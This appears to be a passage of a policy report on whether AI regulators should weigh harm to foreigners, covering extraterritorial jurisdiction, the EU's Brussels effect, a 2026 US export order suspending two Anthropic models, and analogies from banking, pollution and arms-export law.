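| China's generative AI measures | Mainly the public in mainland China | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The Korean people in its purpose; any person in its definition of high-impact AI | Unclear |
| UK institute, 2023 | The UK and humanity | No power to regulate them |
| UK institute, since 2025 | British citizens and those of allies, according to the minister | No power to regulate them |
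| US center, since 2025 | Mainly Americans, through national security | No power to regulate them |

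## How far a regulator may act beyond its borders

The EU could have barred European companies from exporting the AI systems it bans at home, because international law lets a state regulate companies on its own territory wherever their customers live. A regulator's jurisdiction is limited mainly when the developer is abroad.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

A state needs some connection to conduct before it may regulate it. Criddle (2024), in *Extraterritoriality’s Empire*, lists the connections that most international lawyers accept. Three of them matter most for AI:

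- Territory: a state may regulate people, property and conduct within its borders.
- Nationality: it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act.
- Effects: it may regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect within its borders.

A state may also act against foreign conduct that injures its citizens or threatens its security. Any state may punish a short list of crimes, including piracy, genocide and torture, even if it has no link to them, but releasing a dangerous AI model isn't on that list.

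The limits on enforcement are much tighter. In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship in the Mediterranean, and Turkey prosecuted a French officer. The next year the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, left states wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad. But it held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. An American inspector therefore can't enter a laboratory in Beijing without China's consent, whatever American law requires of the company.

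European privacy regulators have struggled to enforce their rules against Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no office in the EU. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in September 2024. Fines from other European authorities had not changed the company's conduct, so the Dutch authority said it would look into holding the directors personally liable. According to AI World's summary of his research, Czerniawski found that enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, outside Europe had been persistently difficult, and he expects the AI Act to face similar constraints.

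### Where the developer is and where the harm falls

Suppose criminals use an American developer's model to attack hospitals in Kenya. A US regulator that orders the developer to tighten its safeguards can base its jurisdiction on both territory and nationality. The company's offices and bank accounts are in the United States, so with the right powers officials could inspect it, fine it or halt a release without asking Kenya. Nobody in Kenya has to obey the order, though officials might need Kenyan help to find out what happened in the hospitals.

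An American regulator is in a weaker position if a Chinese developer's model harms Americans. The effects in the United States give it grounds to make a rule, and it can block the service, fine any American subsidiary or set conditions for selling the model there. But it can't make the developer's staff in China answer questions, and blocking the service does little to stop people from using a model whose weights they have already downloaded.

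If a Chinese developer's model harms Kenyans, the US regulator has almost no grounds to act, because the company, its conduct and the victims are all outside the United States. It would need an indirect link. If the developer also sells in the United States, for example, the regulator could make safe conduct worldwide a condition of market access. Kenya has a stronger claim to regulate the developer because the harm occurs on its territory, but it may have less power to make the company comply.

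A mandate that covered foreigners would mostly matter in the case of the American developer and the Kenyan hospitals. This case needs the least extraterritorial power, because the regulator would only be using its authority over a domestic company for an additional purpose. The concern that American officials would police the world applies mainly to the case of the Chinese developer and the Kenyan victims, where the regulator could do little anyway.

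If a domestic developer worked through a subsidiary abroad, the regulator would have to act through the parent company, because a subsidiary normally has the nationality of the country where it is registered. Lawmakers could prepare for this by making the parent responsible for models that its subsidiaries train or release.

### What Congress has to write

American courts assume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. In *Abitron v. Hetronic*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2023) explained that this presumption against extraterritoriality avoids conflict with other countries and reflects the fact that Congress usually has domestic concerns in mind.

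The modern version dates from *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Australians who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued in New York, alleging fraud committed partly in Florida. The Court held that the main American law against securities fraud covered only shares listed on an American exchange or bought in the United States. The deception in Florida wasn't enough, because the law regulated transactions and these had taken place abroad.

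If Congress wrote an AI law about selling models to Americans, a court might hold that the law didn't cover a model that an American company supplied only to Kenya. To protect foreigners, it would be safer to regulate how companies in the United States train, test and release models, since that conduct is domestic even if all the victims live abroad.

In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the European Community and 26 of its member states sued an American tobacco company under a US law against organised crime, over an alleged scheme to launder drug money. The US Supreme Court held that parts of the law applied abroad because they incorporated other offences that plainly applied there, such as killing Americans overseas. But private parties could claim damages only for injuries suffered in the United States. Under an AI law with similar wording, a regulator might be able to punish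 a developer for deaths in Kenya while the victims' families could not sue.

In *Abitron*, foreign companies put an American firm's trademarks on remote controls for construction equipment, which they made in Europe and sold mostly to customers outside the United States. A jury awarded the American firm about $96 million, according to Justia's *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc* (2023). The Supreme Court set aside the decision upholding the award because U.S. trademark law covered only domestic use of the marks. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Holds that Trademark Statute Applies Only to Domestic Conduct* explains that the justices agreed on the result but split sharply over the test. The five-justice majority focused on where the relevant conduct took place, while the other four would have asked whether the sales were likely to confuse American consumers.

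A US statutory provision applies to conduct abroad only if Congress has "affirmatively and unmistakably instructed" courts to apply it there, as quoted in McDermott Will & Emery's *Supreme Court Limits the Lanham Act's Extraterritorial Reach*. White & Case's analysis of the Lanham Act case adds that a definition of "commerce" broad enough to include foreign trade isn't sufficient. The US law against torture is a good model for such an instruction because it expressly covers torture committed "outside the United States".

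An AI statute meant to protect foreigners could require developers to reduce serious risks to people inside and outside the United States before they release a model from American territory. That wording would cover American developers without regulating conduct abroad. If Congress also wanted to cover a Chinese developer's work in China, it would have to say so in each provision that applied there and specify whether people injured abroad could sue.

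Such wording can easily go wrong. Weeks after *Morrison*, Congress tried to restore the government's power to bring securities fraud cases with foreign elements. But it wrote the change as a rule about which cases courts could hear, and lawyers argued for years over whether it had changed what the law prohibited.

### Acting in the common interest

A state that finds a legal ground for regulating a foreign developer must still decide whether it ought to. *Ryngaert's Selfless Intervention* (Ryngaert, 2021) summarises the case for acting from his 2020 book, *Selfless Intervention*. He argues that a weak link to a state's territory can be enough to justify regulating if the rule serves an interest that the international community recognises, preferably in a treaty. One of his examples is an agreement that requires countries to turn away foreign ships that have fished illegally, or refuse them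 services, even if the fishing happened far from those countries' ports.

The same reasoning might let the United States close its market to a Chinese developer whose model endangers Kenyans. But no comparable treaty requires states to turn away untested AI models, so the United States would have a weaker claim to be acting for everyone. Ryngaert also asks states to restrain themselves by giving affected foreigners a voice, accepting equivalent foreign rules and compensating people harmed by their own rules.

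In an earlier chapter for Sela and Amir's *Extraterritorialities in Occupied Worlds*, Ryngaert accepts that action by one state is second best, but defends it as a way to press other states to agree on something better when the alternative may be that nobody acts. He also concedes that selfless intervention is "somewhat of a mirage". Governments rarely act for the common interest unless they also gain from it, and a state with strict rules often applies them abroad partly to protect its own companies from less regulated competitors. Protection with a selfish motive can still be worth having, but the motive is a reason to check whether a rule that officials defend as protecting Kenyans makes them any safer or merely keeps out a Chinese competitor.

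Criddle thinks much of this practice is unlawful. International law gives every people a right to self-determination, which he reads as a right to decide which laws govern it within its territory. In his view, a foreign law that applies there without the people's acceptance violates this right, even if it benefits them and even if the foreign state never enforces it. He compares living under such a law to living under a master, even a kind one.

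He makes three objections to the argument from the common interest. First, states tend to legislate for foreigners after failing to persuade other countries to adopt the same policy, so such laws are poor evidence of a shared interest. Second, the benefits are often unequal, and critics of the GDPR say it has kept African businesses from taking full part in the digital economy. Third, authoritarian governments can make the same argument. China's 2020 security law for Hong Kong covers political speech anywhere in the world, and officials used it to charge an American citizen who ran a campaign group in Washington.

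The EU, Brazil, China and India all regulate foreign companies that handle their residents' data. Criddle, who presents his view as a challenge to conventional wisdom, considers such laws wrongful even when the company chose to serve those residents. The legal scholar Anupam Chander, whom he cites, holds that democracy entitles a country to apply its own laws to companies that serve its people online. For AI services, Chander's position is more convincing than Criddle's. Canadians, like Americans, have a right to govern themselves, and an American company that dislikes Canada's rules can stop selling there.

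Criddle and Ryngaert disagree less about the gravest AI risks. Criddle allows a state to apply its law abroad if the law reflects a norm that the people there have accepted by treaty or custom. Nearly every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, so a rule against models that help people make such weapons would have a good justification on either view. But the convention doesn't specify how much testing a developer must do, so one country would still be choosing the details. A ban on monitoring workers' emotions would have no comparable basis in treaty or custom.

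Criddle's objection hardly applies to the American developer whose model harms Kenyans, because he accepts that a state may regulate its own nationals. He also recommends relying on the no-harm rule instead of extraterritorial law, and that rule gives the American regulator a reason to restrain the developer.

### The Brussels effect

The EU can influence what companies do in other countries without giving them orders there. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, explains its two forms. In the de facto form, companies apply EU standards everywhere because that costs less than making a separate product for Europe. In the de jure form, other governments copy EU law. The GDPR had both effects. Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide, and it inspired Brazil's data protection law.

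For someone in Kenya, the de facto Brussels effect, in which companies choose to follow EU rules outside Europe, matters more at first. A safeguard built for Europe protects Kenyans only if the developer keeps it in the version sold to them. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) predicted that companies would adopt parts of the AI Act worldwide but generally not its bans, because a company can withdraw a banned product from Europe and keep selling it elsewhere. *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* (Almada, 2025) also expects the Act to have limited reach as a global standard.

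Crum also doubts that the Act will become the world's template, because he thinks the risks of AI are too uncertain and the Act too open-ended. He expects governments to experiment and borrow from one another instead. The political climate has worsened as well. At the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration that covered many of the same concerns as the Act.

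Among the largest American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, while Meta refused. Meta released its Llama 4 models that April under a licence that excluded people and companies based in the EU. Developers can therefore sometimes treat the European market separately, in which case European rules do not protect Kenyans.

Smaller companies have less choice. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) examines how the Act might affect businesses in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. A credit score produced in Nairobi may fall under the Act if a European lender relies on it, while a fraud detection tool that an African bank uses only internally probably doesn't. Even a company outside the Act's scope may have to meet similar requirements because a European customer writes them into a contract, and it may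 lose the business if it can't supply evidence of testing and human oversight.

Okoro and Radeljić worked from legal texts and invented business scenarios, so their study identifies ways companies might come under pressure but doesn't measure how many have changed their conduct. Their timetable doesn't reflect the July postponement of many high-risk duties. The pressure they describe falls on African companies that serve Europeans. It may improve products used in Africa, but its purpose is to protect people in Europe.

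Critics in countries affected by EU rules, including Guatemala, call this regulatory imperialism. Local companies must pay to comply with rules written by officials nobody in their country elected, and they may then press their own government to impose the same rules on their competitors. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, accuse Bradford of treating compliance as agreement. Meta earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe and received a €1.2 billion privacy fine in 2023. They argue that Meta changed its practices to avoid such costs, which is weak evidence that anyone outside Europe accepts European values.

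Marco Almada and Anca Radu argued in 2024 that the AI Act relies on methods from product safety law, which suit dangers that engineers can measure and test for, such as a machine that injures its operator. These methods work less well for rights such as equality or free expression, where small harms may add up without any single serious failure. If other countries copy the Act, they may also copy its weak protection for those rights. The EU could then export its legal text while losing influence over the values it wanted the text to spread, and find it harder to argue later for a stronger international standard.

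### Protecting people without asking them

Kenyans would hardly object if an American regulator made a developer fix a flaw in its model that exposed their hospitals to attack, even if nobody had consulted them. Someone who is endangering a stranger doesn't need the stranger's permission to stop. If the regulator left the model alone, the developer would be deciding for Kenyans, also without consulting them.

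Consultation matters more when the precaution takes away something that foreigners value. Suppose the regulator makes the developer remove detailed medical advice from a model because criminals could misuse it. Patients in Boston can see a doctor instead, but for some patients in rural Kenya the model may offer the best medical advice available. They might reasonably accept a risk that Americans would refuse. A regulator that decides for them without consulting them assumes that their circumstances are the same as its own public's, and it may decide wrongly even if it gives their lives equal weight.

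Asking the Kenyan government would help, though ministers may have priorities other than patients, and some governments are themselves the danger people need protection from. The regulator could also consult clinicians and patients' groups directly, without giving any of them a veto.

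## The June 2026 US order barring foreigners from two AI models

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign citizens from using its two most powerful AI models. Because the company is American, officials needed no authority over anyone abroad. The order lasted less than three weeks. It restricted a model that attackers might misuse, but also took it away from people abroad who could have used it to defend themselves.

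### From the first testers to the shutdown

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. A hospital's security staff can use that skill to fix weaknesses, and criminals can use it to break in. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the company limited an early version, Mythos Preview, to about 200 organisations, including the US government, after the model identified thousands of vulnerabilities.

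Anthropic launched two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for businesses, describes Fable 5 as a model for the general public with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, available only to selected users. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

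On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The requirement covered people abroad and foreign citizens living in the United States who were not permanent residents, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut down both models for everyone.

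Some early testers kept their access to Mythos Preview, including Cisco, which makes network equipment, and Dragos, which protects industrial systems. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Their foreign employees could use the model too. The company that runs Kenya's power grid could not use it, even though a Kenyan engineer at one of the American companies could use it to protect an American grid.

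The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Anthropic had agreed to let federal authorities test its future models before release, and that it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of safeguard failures.

| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
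|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public | Selected users |
| 12 to 26 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 to 30 June | Nobody | More than 100 US organisations |
| After the controls ended | The general public | Selected users |

### An export control without a shipment

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, normally publishes lists of items that need a licence. It can also send a company a confidential "is informed" letter, which requires that company alone to get a licence. Greenberg Traurig describes the June letter as the first known use of export controls against a particular leading AI model.

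According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd that officials used a rule about a few countries' military intelligence services to bar every foreign national.

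It was also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives answers but not the model's weights. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. When the order came out, Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none.

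The department could reply that rivals can obtain some of the technology indirectly by training their own models on Fable's answers. Lawfare, a website on national security law, considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

Neither legal ground required officials to weigh harm to people abroad. The rule on military intelligence treats foreigners as possible attackers and gives officials no reason to consider whether foreigners might also be victims.

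### Whose risks the order weighed

The administration said it issued the order because hostile actors might get around Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He also testified that no other department had reviewed the letter (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS doesn't need their approval to send an "is informed" letter, so no diplomat had to consider how the order would affect allies.

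The government does not appear to have published its evaluation, so outsiders can't tell how much weight, if any, it gave to harm abroad. The order's design offers some evidence, because a government that feared attacks by foreigners but gave no weight to attacks on them might have written the same order. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 to attack a hospital in Nairobi, while the hospital's staff could not have used it to find the security flaws in their systems first.

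Counting only domestic effects (w = 0) would also make a nationality ban look like it does little harm, because most of the people who lose access don't count. The remaining harms are mainly the developer's lost sales and the disruption to American firms with foreign staff. Anthropic's shutdown made the order much more harmful to Americans, and American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

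The order may reflect the limits of officials' powers more than their priorities. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026), a commentary for a Washington think tank, describes the order as a hasty response with the only tool available. An export control can restrict foreigners' access, but it can't easily make a developer repair a safeguard for everyone. If Congress had given a regulator the power to suspend a dangerous model, officials could have protected Americans and foreigners with the same order.

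### Whether foreigners were safer

People abroad may have gained from the shutdown, even if officials weren't thinking of them. An attacker needs only one flaw to break into a hospital's computers, so the hospital has to fix every serious one. A clinic with no security staff would have got little use from Fable 5, but someone else could have used it to attack the clinic. Loveless gives the legal version of this case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, where the cautious course for officials who fear that dangerous capabilities are reaching foreign users is to stop access first and argue about the technical evidence afterwards.

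The case against the order is that it left security flaws unfixed. A bank in Lagos with capable engineers lost a tool for finding them, while attackers could switch to other models. Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. If so, the order hindered defenders more than attackers. But Anthropic had a large commercial interest in that conclusion, and outsiders can't check it without the government's evidence.

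The two models also posed different risks. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so a failure of its safeguards might have helped criminals everywhere. ENISA was a known public agency that Anthropic had chosen as a tester, and it was very unlikely to attack anyone. Each extra organisation with access adds a risk of theft or leaks, but this applies to American companies as much as to European agencies. The danger of misuse is therefore a reasonable argument for suspending Fable 5 but a poor one for cutting off ENISA.

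Foreigners may still have benefited from the access that American companies kept. If Cisco used Mythos Preview to find a flaw in its own equipment, it could send the fix to customers in every country. Foreigners would benefit less if an American power company found a flaw in its own systems and fixed it without telling anyone. For the four days when only American organisations had Mythos 5, foreigners' protection depended on what those organisations fixed and whom they told.

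By the earlier test, the order helped foreigners only if the attacks it prevented abroad (F) outweighed the protection and other uses that people abroad lost (L). Nobody has published a count of either. The shutdown was short, so it is likely that few organisations suffered an attack that Fable 5 would have prevented and that few attackers gave up for good.

### Reactions abroad and access since

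On 22 June, while both models were offline, the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems might be months away. According to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, the partners urged organisations to use AI to strengthen their defences but did not name any AI company. The advice was sound, but the US had just barred citizens of the other four countries from two of the best tools for following it, even though a British institute had helped to test one of them.

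Critics in the United States also noticed the effect on allies. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who called the order "cartoonish" and pointed out that the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China while keeping Britain from using the best American models. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, replied in effect that Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as dangerous.

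European officials sought a promise that the US would not repeat the order. Leaders at the G7 summit in June discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to leading American models. Later that month the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Reiners reports that when Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign, his main request was guaranteed access to American chips and models, which he did not get. In July the European Commission proposed a cybersecurity plan, and Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) linked it to Europe's dependence on American models.

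Reiners considers European fears of an American "kill switch" overblown, because shutting off profitable companies would be a self-destructive way to pressure allies. Reiners may be right about American motives, but a hospital that loses its security tool in an emergency suffers the same harm whether or not Washington meant to coerce it. Reiners also warns that Europeans may turn to Chinese open-weight models, which American officials cannot switch off. Anyone who downloads such a model can try to remove its safeguards, so repeated American shutdowns could leave people everywhere less safe.

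Fable 5 returned worldwide, but the strongest cyber capabilities have not always been available to everyone at launch. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would release its Astra model broadly but initially limit its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. Under an executive order signed ten days before the June letter, developers can choose to show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to select "trusted partners" for early access. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow that process. Whether a foreign hospital or agency gets early access therefore depends on an American company and American officials.

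### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Six months later the US government and the developers had to decide how much to tell other countries about a danger that affected them all. In a joint statement dated 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods.

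Anthropic had been more open in July. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), it described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher, because neither attack affected any system in use. The weaknesses announced in December concerned cryptography in use, so publishing the details could have helped attackers in every country. Secrecy protected foreigners as well as Americans, at least until they had time to switch to other cryptography.

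The US government gave the first public warning on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA), its signals intelligence agency, urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA also published guidance on which older methods to remove. For systems that can't yet switch, the guidance suggests larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap.

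Britain had better information than most countries. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He could therefore confirm that the discovery was new and valid, but he told those asking who had made it to contact the NSA. The NCSC left its deadlines unchanged, including the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, but Germany's cybersecurity authorities did not rule out shorter ones. The European Commission shared the American concern, according to *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026), which also reported the German position.

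A country without a classified channel could still adopt the new standards, which are public. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect those standards. A ministry in Nairobi could follow the American guidance without knowing which algorithm was at risk, and many people would get the protection through automatic software updates. But the ministry could not tell which of its systems to replace first, and some replacements need new hardware. Delay is risky because adversaries can store encrypted messages now and read them later.

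Whitehouse expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security" and not to help criminals. If so, the main danger to the ministry comes from foreign intelligence services. The NSA, one of the most capable of these, protects American systems but also collects intelligence abroad, so it could gain from a weakness that another country hasn't fixed. There is no public evidence that it has exploited this one. Still, the conflict of interest makes it easy to understand why European officials and researchers fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies to judge the security of their infrastructure, as *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports.

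American officials did mention the rest of the world this time. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who wanted AI companies to act "in the best interest of the American people and the world". He then called the safety, security and prosperity of Americans the administration's "North Star". This is consistent with a government willing to protect foreigners when the same step protects its own public. In December, American and foreign interests largely coincided because Americans also communicate with banks, suppliers and allies abroad.

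### Emergency decisions and ordinary rules

The June order showed that a government can make a domestic developer withdraw a model worldwide within hours. The US government therefore has the power to protect foreigners from an American model, at least for as long as the courts allow it. The order also showed how hard it is to sort users by nationality, which gives developers a reason besides cost to apply a safeguard to everybody.

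Neither episode is good evidence of how an ordinary regulator would weigh risks to foreigners. An export control agency made the June decision for national security reasons, in secret and without the usual review. The December disclosure was partly the companies' own choice. A regulator writing a testing rule would normally have months to publish its reasoning and hear objections, including from abroad. Both cases also concerned cybersecurity, where harm abroad can easily spread to the regulator's own country. They offer little guidance on a medical model that misses cancers in Nairobi, because no emergency would force American officials to look at it.

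## What a mandate covering foreigners would require

Some governments already have laws that require bank supervisors, environmental agencies and officials who license arms exports to consider harm abroad as part of their ordinary work. None of these laws concerns AI, but anyone drafting a mandate for an AI regulator can borrow from them.

### Bank supervisors

Australian companies own New Zealand's four largest banks, so a decision in Sydney about a failing bank could cut off credit in Auckland. In January 2004 the two countries' finance ministers proposed integrating their bank supervision more closely, and both parliaments passed matching laws in 2006.

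Australia's *Financial Sector Legislation Amendment (Trans-Tasman Banking Supervision) Act 2006* requires the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, to avoid, "to the extent reasonably practicable", any action likely to harm financial stability in New Zealand. If APRA has reasonable cause to expect such harm from an action, it must first consult the relevant New Zealand authorities and consider their advice, unless urgency makes this impractical. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Amendment Act 2006* places the same duty on New Zealand's supervisor for Australia's benefit.

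Under the Australian act, harmful action includes interfering with an outsourcing arrangement, which would cover an order that stopped an Australian parent company from running its New Zealand bank's computers. But APRA must balance its duty to New Zealand against its other objectives, which under the same act include promoting financial stability in Australia. APRA's decision is still valid even if it ignores the duty altogether.

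The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Trans-Tasman cooperation* calls the two laws "a path-breaking advance". The Council of Financial Regulators' *Trans-Tasman Council on Banking Supervision* reports that the agencies did more joint planning after the 2008 financial crisis and signed a memorandum in 2010 on handling a bank in distress. No large bank that operates in both countries has failed since 2006, so nobody knows whether APRA would accept a loss in Australia to prevent a bigger one in New Zealand.

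The EU asks less of its bank supervisors. Article 7 of the Capital Requirements Directive requires them to "duly consider" how their decisions might affect financial stability in the other member states concerned, especially in an emergency. The article doesn't require them to avoid harming those states, and it doesn't cover countries outside the EU. Supervisors rarely publish their reasoning about individual banks, so outsiders can't tell how often Article 7 has changed a decision.

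### Pollution and public works

Section 115 of the US Clean Air Act, *International air pollution*, is stronger on paper. The duty begins when the head of the EPA concludes from an international agency's reports that American pollution endangers health or welfare in another country, or when the secretary of state asks the EPA to act. The EPA must then notify the governor of the state where the pollution starts, and the state must revise its pollution plan to prevent or eliminate the danger. The process includes inviting the affected country to public hearings, and the reciprocity condition applies to all of it.

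In January 1981, days before President Carter left office, the EPA's head concluded that American emissions were contributing to acid rain in Canada and that Canada met the reciprocity condition. His successors at the agency did not act on that conclusion. New York and other states sued, but in 1986 a federal appeals court ruled against them because the EPA had reached its conclusion without inviting public comment. The agency appears never to have used section 115 to make a state revise its plan. In 1990, Congress passed a general law that reduced the pollution.

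Carter had already dealt with other environmental harm abroad in *Executive Order 12114* (National Archives, 1979). The order requires federal agencies to prepare and consider an environmental document before taking certain major actions with significant effects outside the United States. For example, before the US finances a dam in one country that could cut off another country's water, officials must study the effect on the second country, but they may still go ahead. The order exempts intelligence work, arms transfers, export licences and many national security decisions, so an AI order with the same exemptions would not have covered the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models.

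GAO's *International Environment* (1994), a review by Congress's audit office, estimated that agencies had carried out more than 500 assessments of actions abroad since 1979. Companies applying for EPA permits had prepared about 200 of them. Practice varied widely because the order covers some projects only if the affected country isn't "participating" or "otherwise involved". The National Science Foundation skipped an assessment for a laboratory in Chile because Chile's government was taking part. The US Air Force in Europe carried out reviews it could have avoided on the same grounds. GAO also found that the order didn't require agencies to consider alternatives or ask for public comment.

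The EPA's procedures under the order were still in force in June 2026, according to the eCFR's *Purpose and policy* page. Later that month the agency proposed revising both these and its procedures for domestic reviews. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Narrows NEPA Analysis for Climate Impacts* reports that the domestic reviews would generally leave out effects that are "geographically remote".

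The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty mainly among European countries, gives neighbours a larger role. Before a government approves a listed project that is likely to cause significant harm across a border, such as a nuclear power station, it must notify the country at risk. If that country wants to take part, the two governments consult, and people in the affected country can comment on the environmental assessment. The approving government must take the results into account but may still go ahead. In 2019 the treaty's members found that Belarus had broken the rules when it chose a site for a nuclear plant near Lithuania's capital, but the plant began producing electricity the next year.

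### Arms exports

The Arms Trade Treaty's *Export and Export Assessment* article can require a government to refuse to permit an arms export. Officials must assess whether the weapons could help someone commit a serious violation of human rights or the laws of war, among other harms. They must also consider measures that would reduce the danger. If an "overriding risk" remains, they "shall not authorize the export". Another article prohibits some exports outright, without this assessment, according to SIPRI (2021), a Swedish research institute.

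Deciding what counts as overriding is difficult. A working group has spent years on a voluntary guide to such terms, according to a chair's report for the Arms Trade Treaty (2024). Control Arms (2026), a campaign coalition, offers a checklist with which officials judge how likely the harm is after any precautions, then how serious it would be, and combine the two into a low, medium or high risk. This makes decisions easier to compare, though two governments can still rate the same sale differently.

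In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court relied partly on the treaty when it ordered the government to stop exporting parts for F-35 fighter jets to Israel. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the appeals court should have left the risk assessment to the government, and gave the government six weeks to reassess the licence.

### Carter's order on hazardous exports

In 1977 the United States banned the sale of children's sleepwear treated with Tris, a flame retardant that causes cancer. Within nine months companies had shipped an estimated 2.4 million Tris-treated garments abroad (Scherr 1982, *Reagan to U.S. Exporters*). Congress responded in 1978 by amending the consumer product and pesticide laws so that foreign governments would learn about such goods and could decide whether to accept them.

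Carter wanted to go further. His officials published a draft policy in August 1980 and received comments from about 200 groups. Multinational Monitor (1980) warned that Reagan could dismantle a policy that rested only on a presidential order. Carter signed the order on 15 January 1981, five days before he left office. It required an export licence for a few extremely hazardous substances, which officials would grant only in exceptional cases and only if the importing country knew the facts and did not object. Reagan (1981) revoked it 33 days later in *Executive Order 12290* to minimise the "regulatory burden".

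The notices required by statute lasted longer. Scherr, an environmental lawyer who supported them, says they enabled South Korea to reject contaminated animal fats and Canada to stop a shipment of children's lamps coated in lead paint. In 1982 the Commerce and State departments proposed ending the notices for individual chemical shipments, partly because many developing countries lacked the scientific staff to use them. Scherr replied that this was a reason for the exporting country to do more. EPA officials, who ran the system, said it was not much work. Congress kept the notices, and versions of them are still in US law.

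### Choices for the drafter

The laws differ most in what the authority must do and how it can avoid doing it.

| Law | What the authority must do | How it can avoid protecting foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| Australian and New Zealand banking laws | Consult, and avoid the harm where practicable | Put stability at home first |
| EU Capital Requirements Directive | Consider the effect on other member states | Consider it and change nothing |
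| US Clean Air Act, section 115 | Make a state reduce the danger | Never make the finding that triggers the duty |
| US Executive Order 12114 | Prepare a document and consider it | Claim an exemption |
| Espoo Convention | Notify, assess and consult | Go ahead anyway |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Refuse the export if the risk is overriding | Find that the risk isn't overriding |

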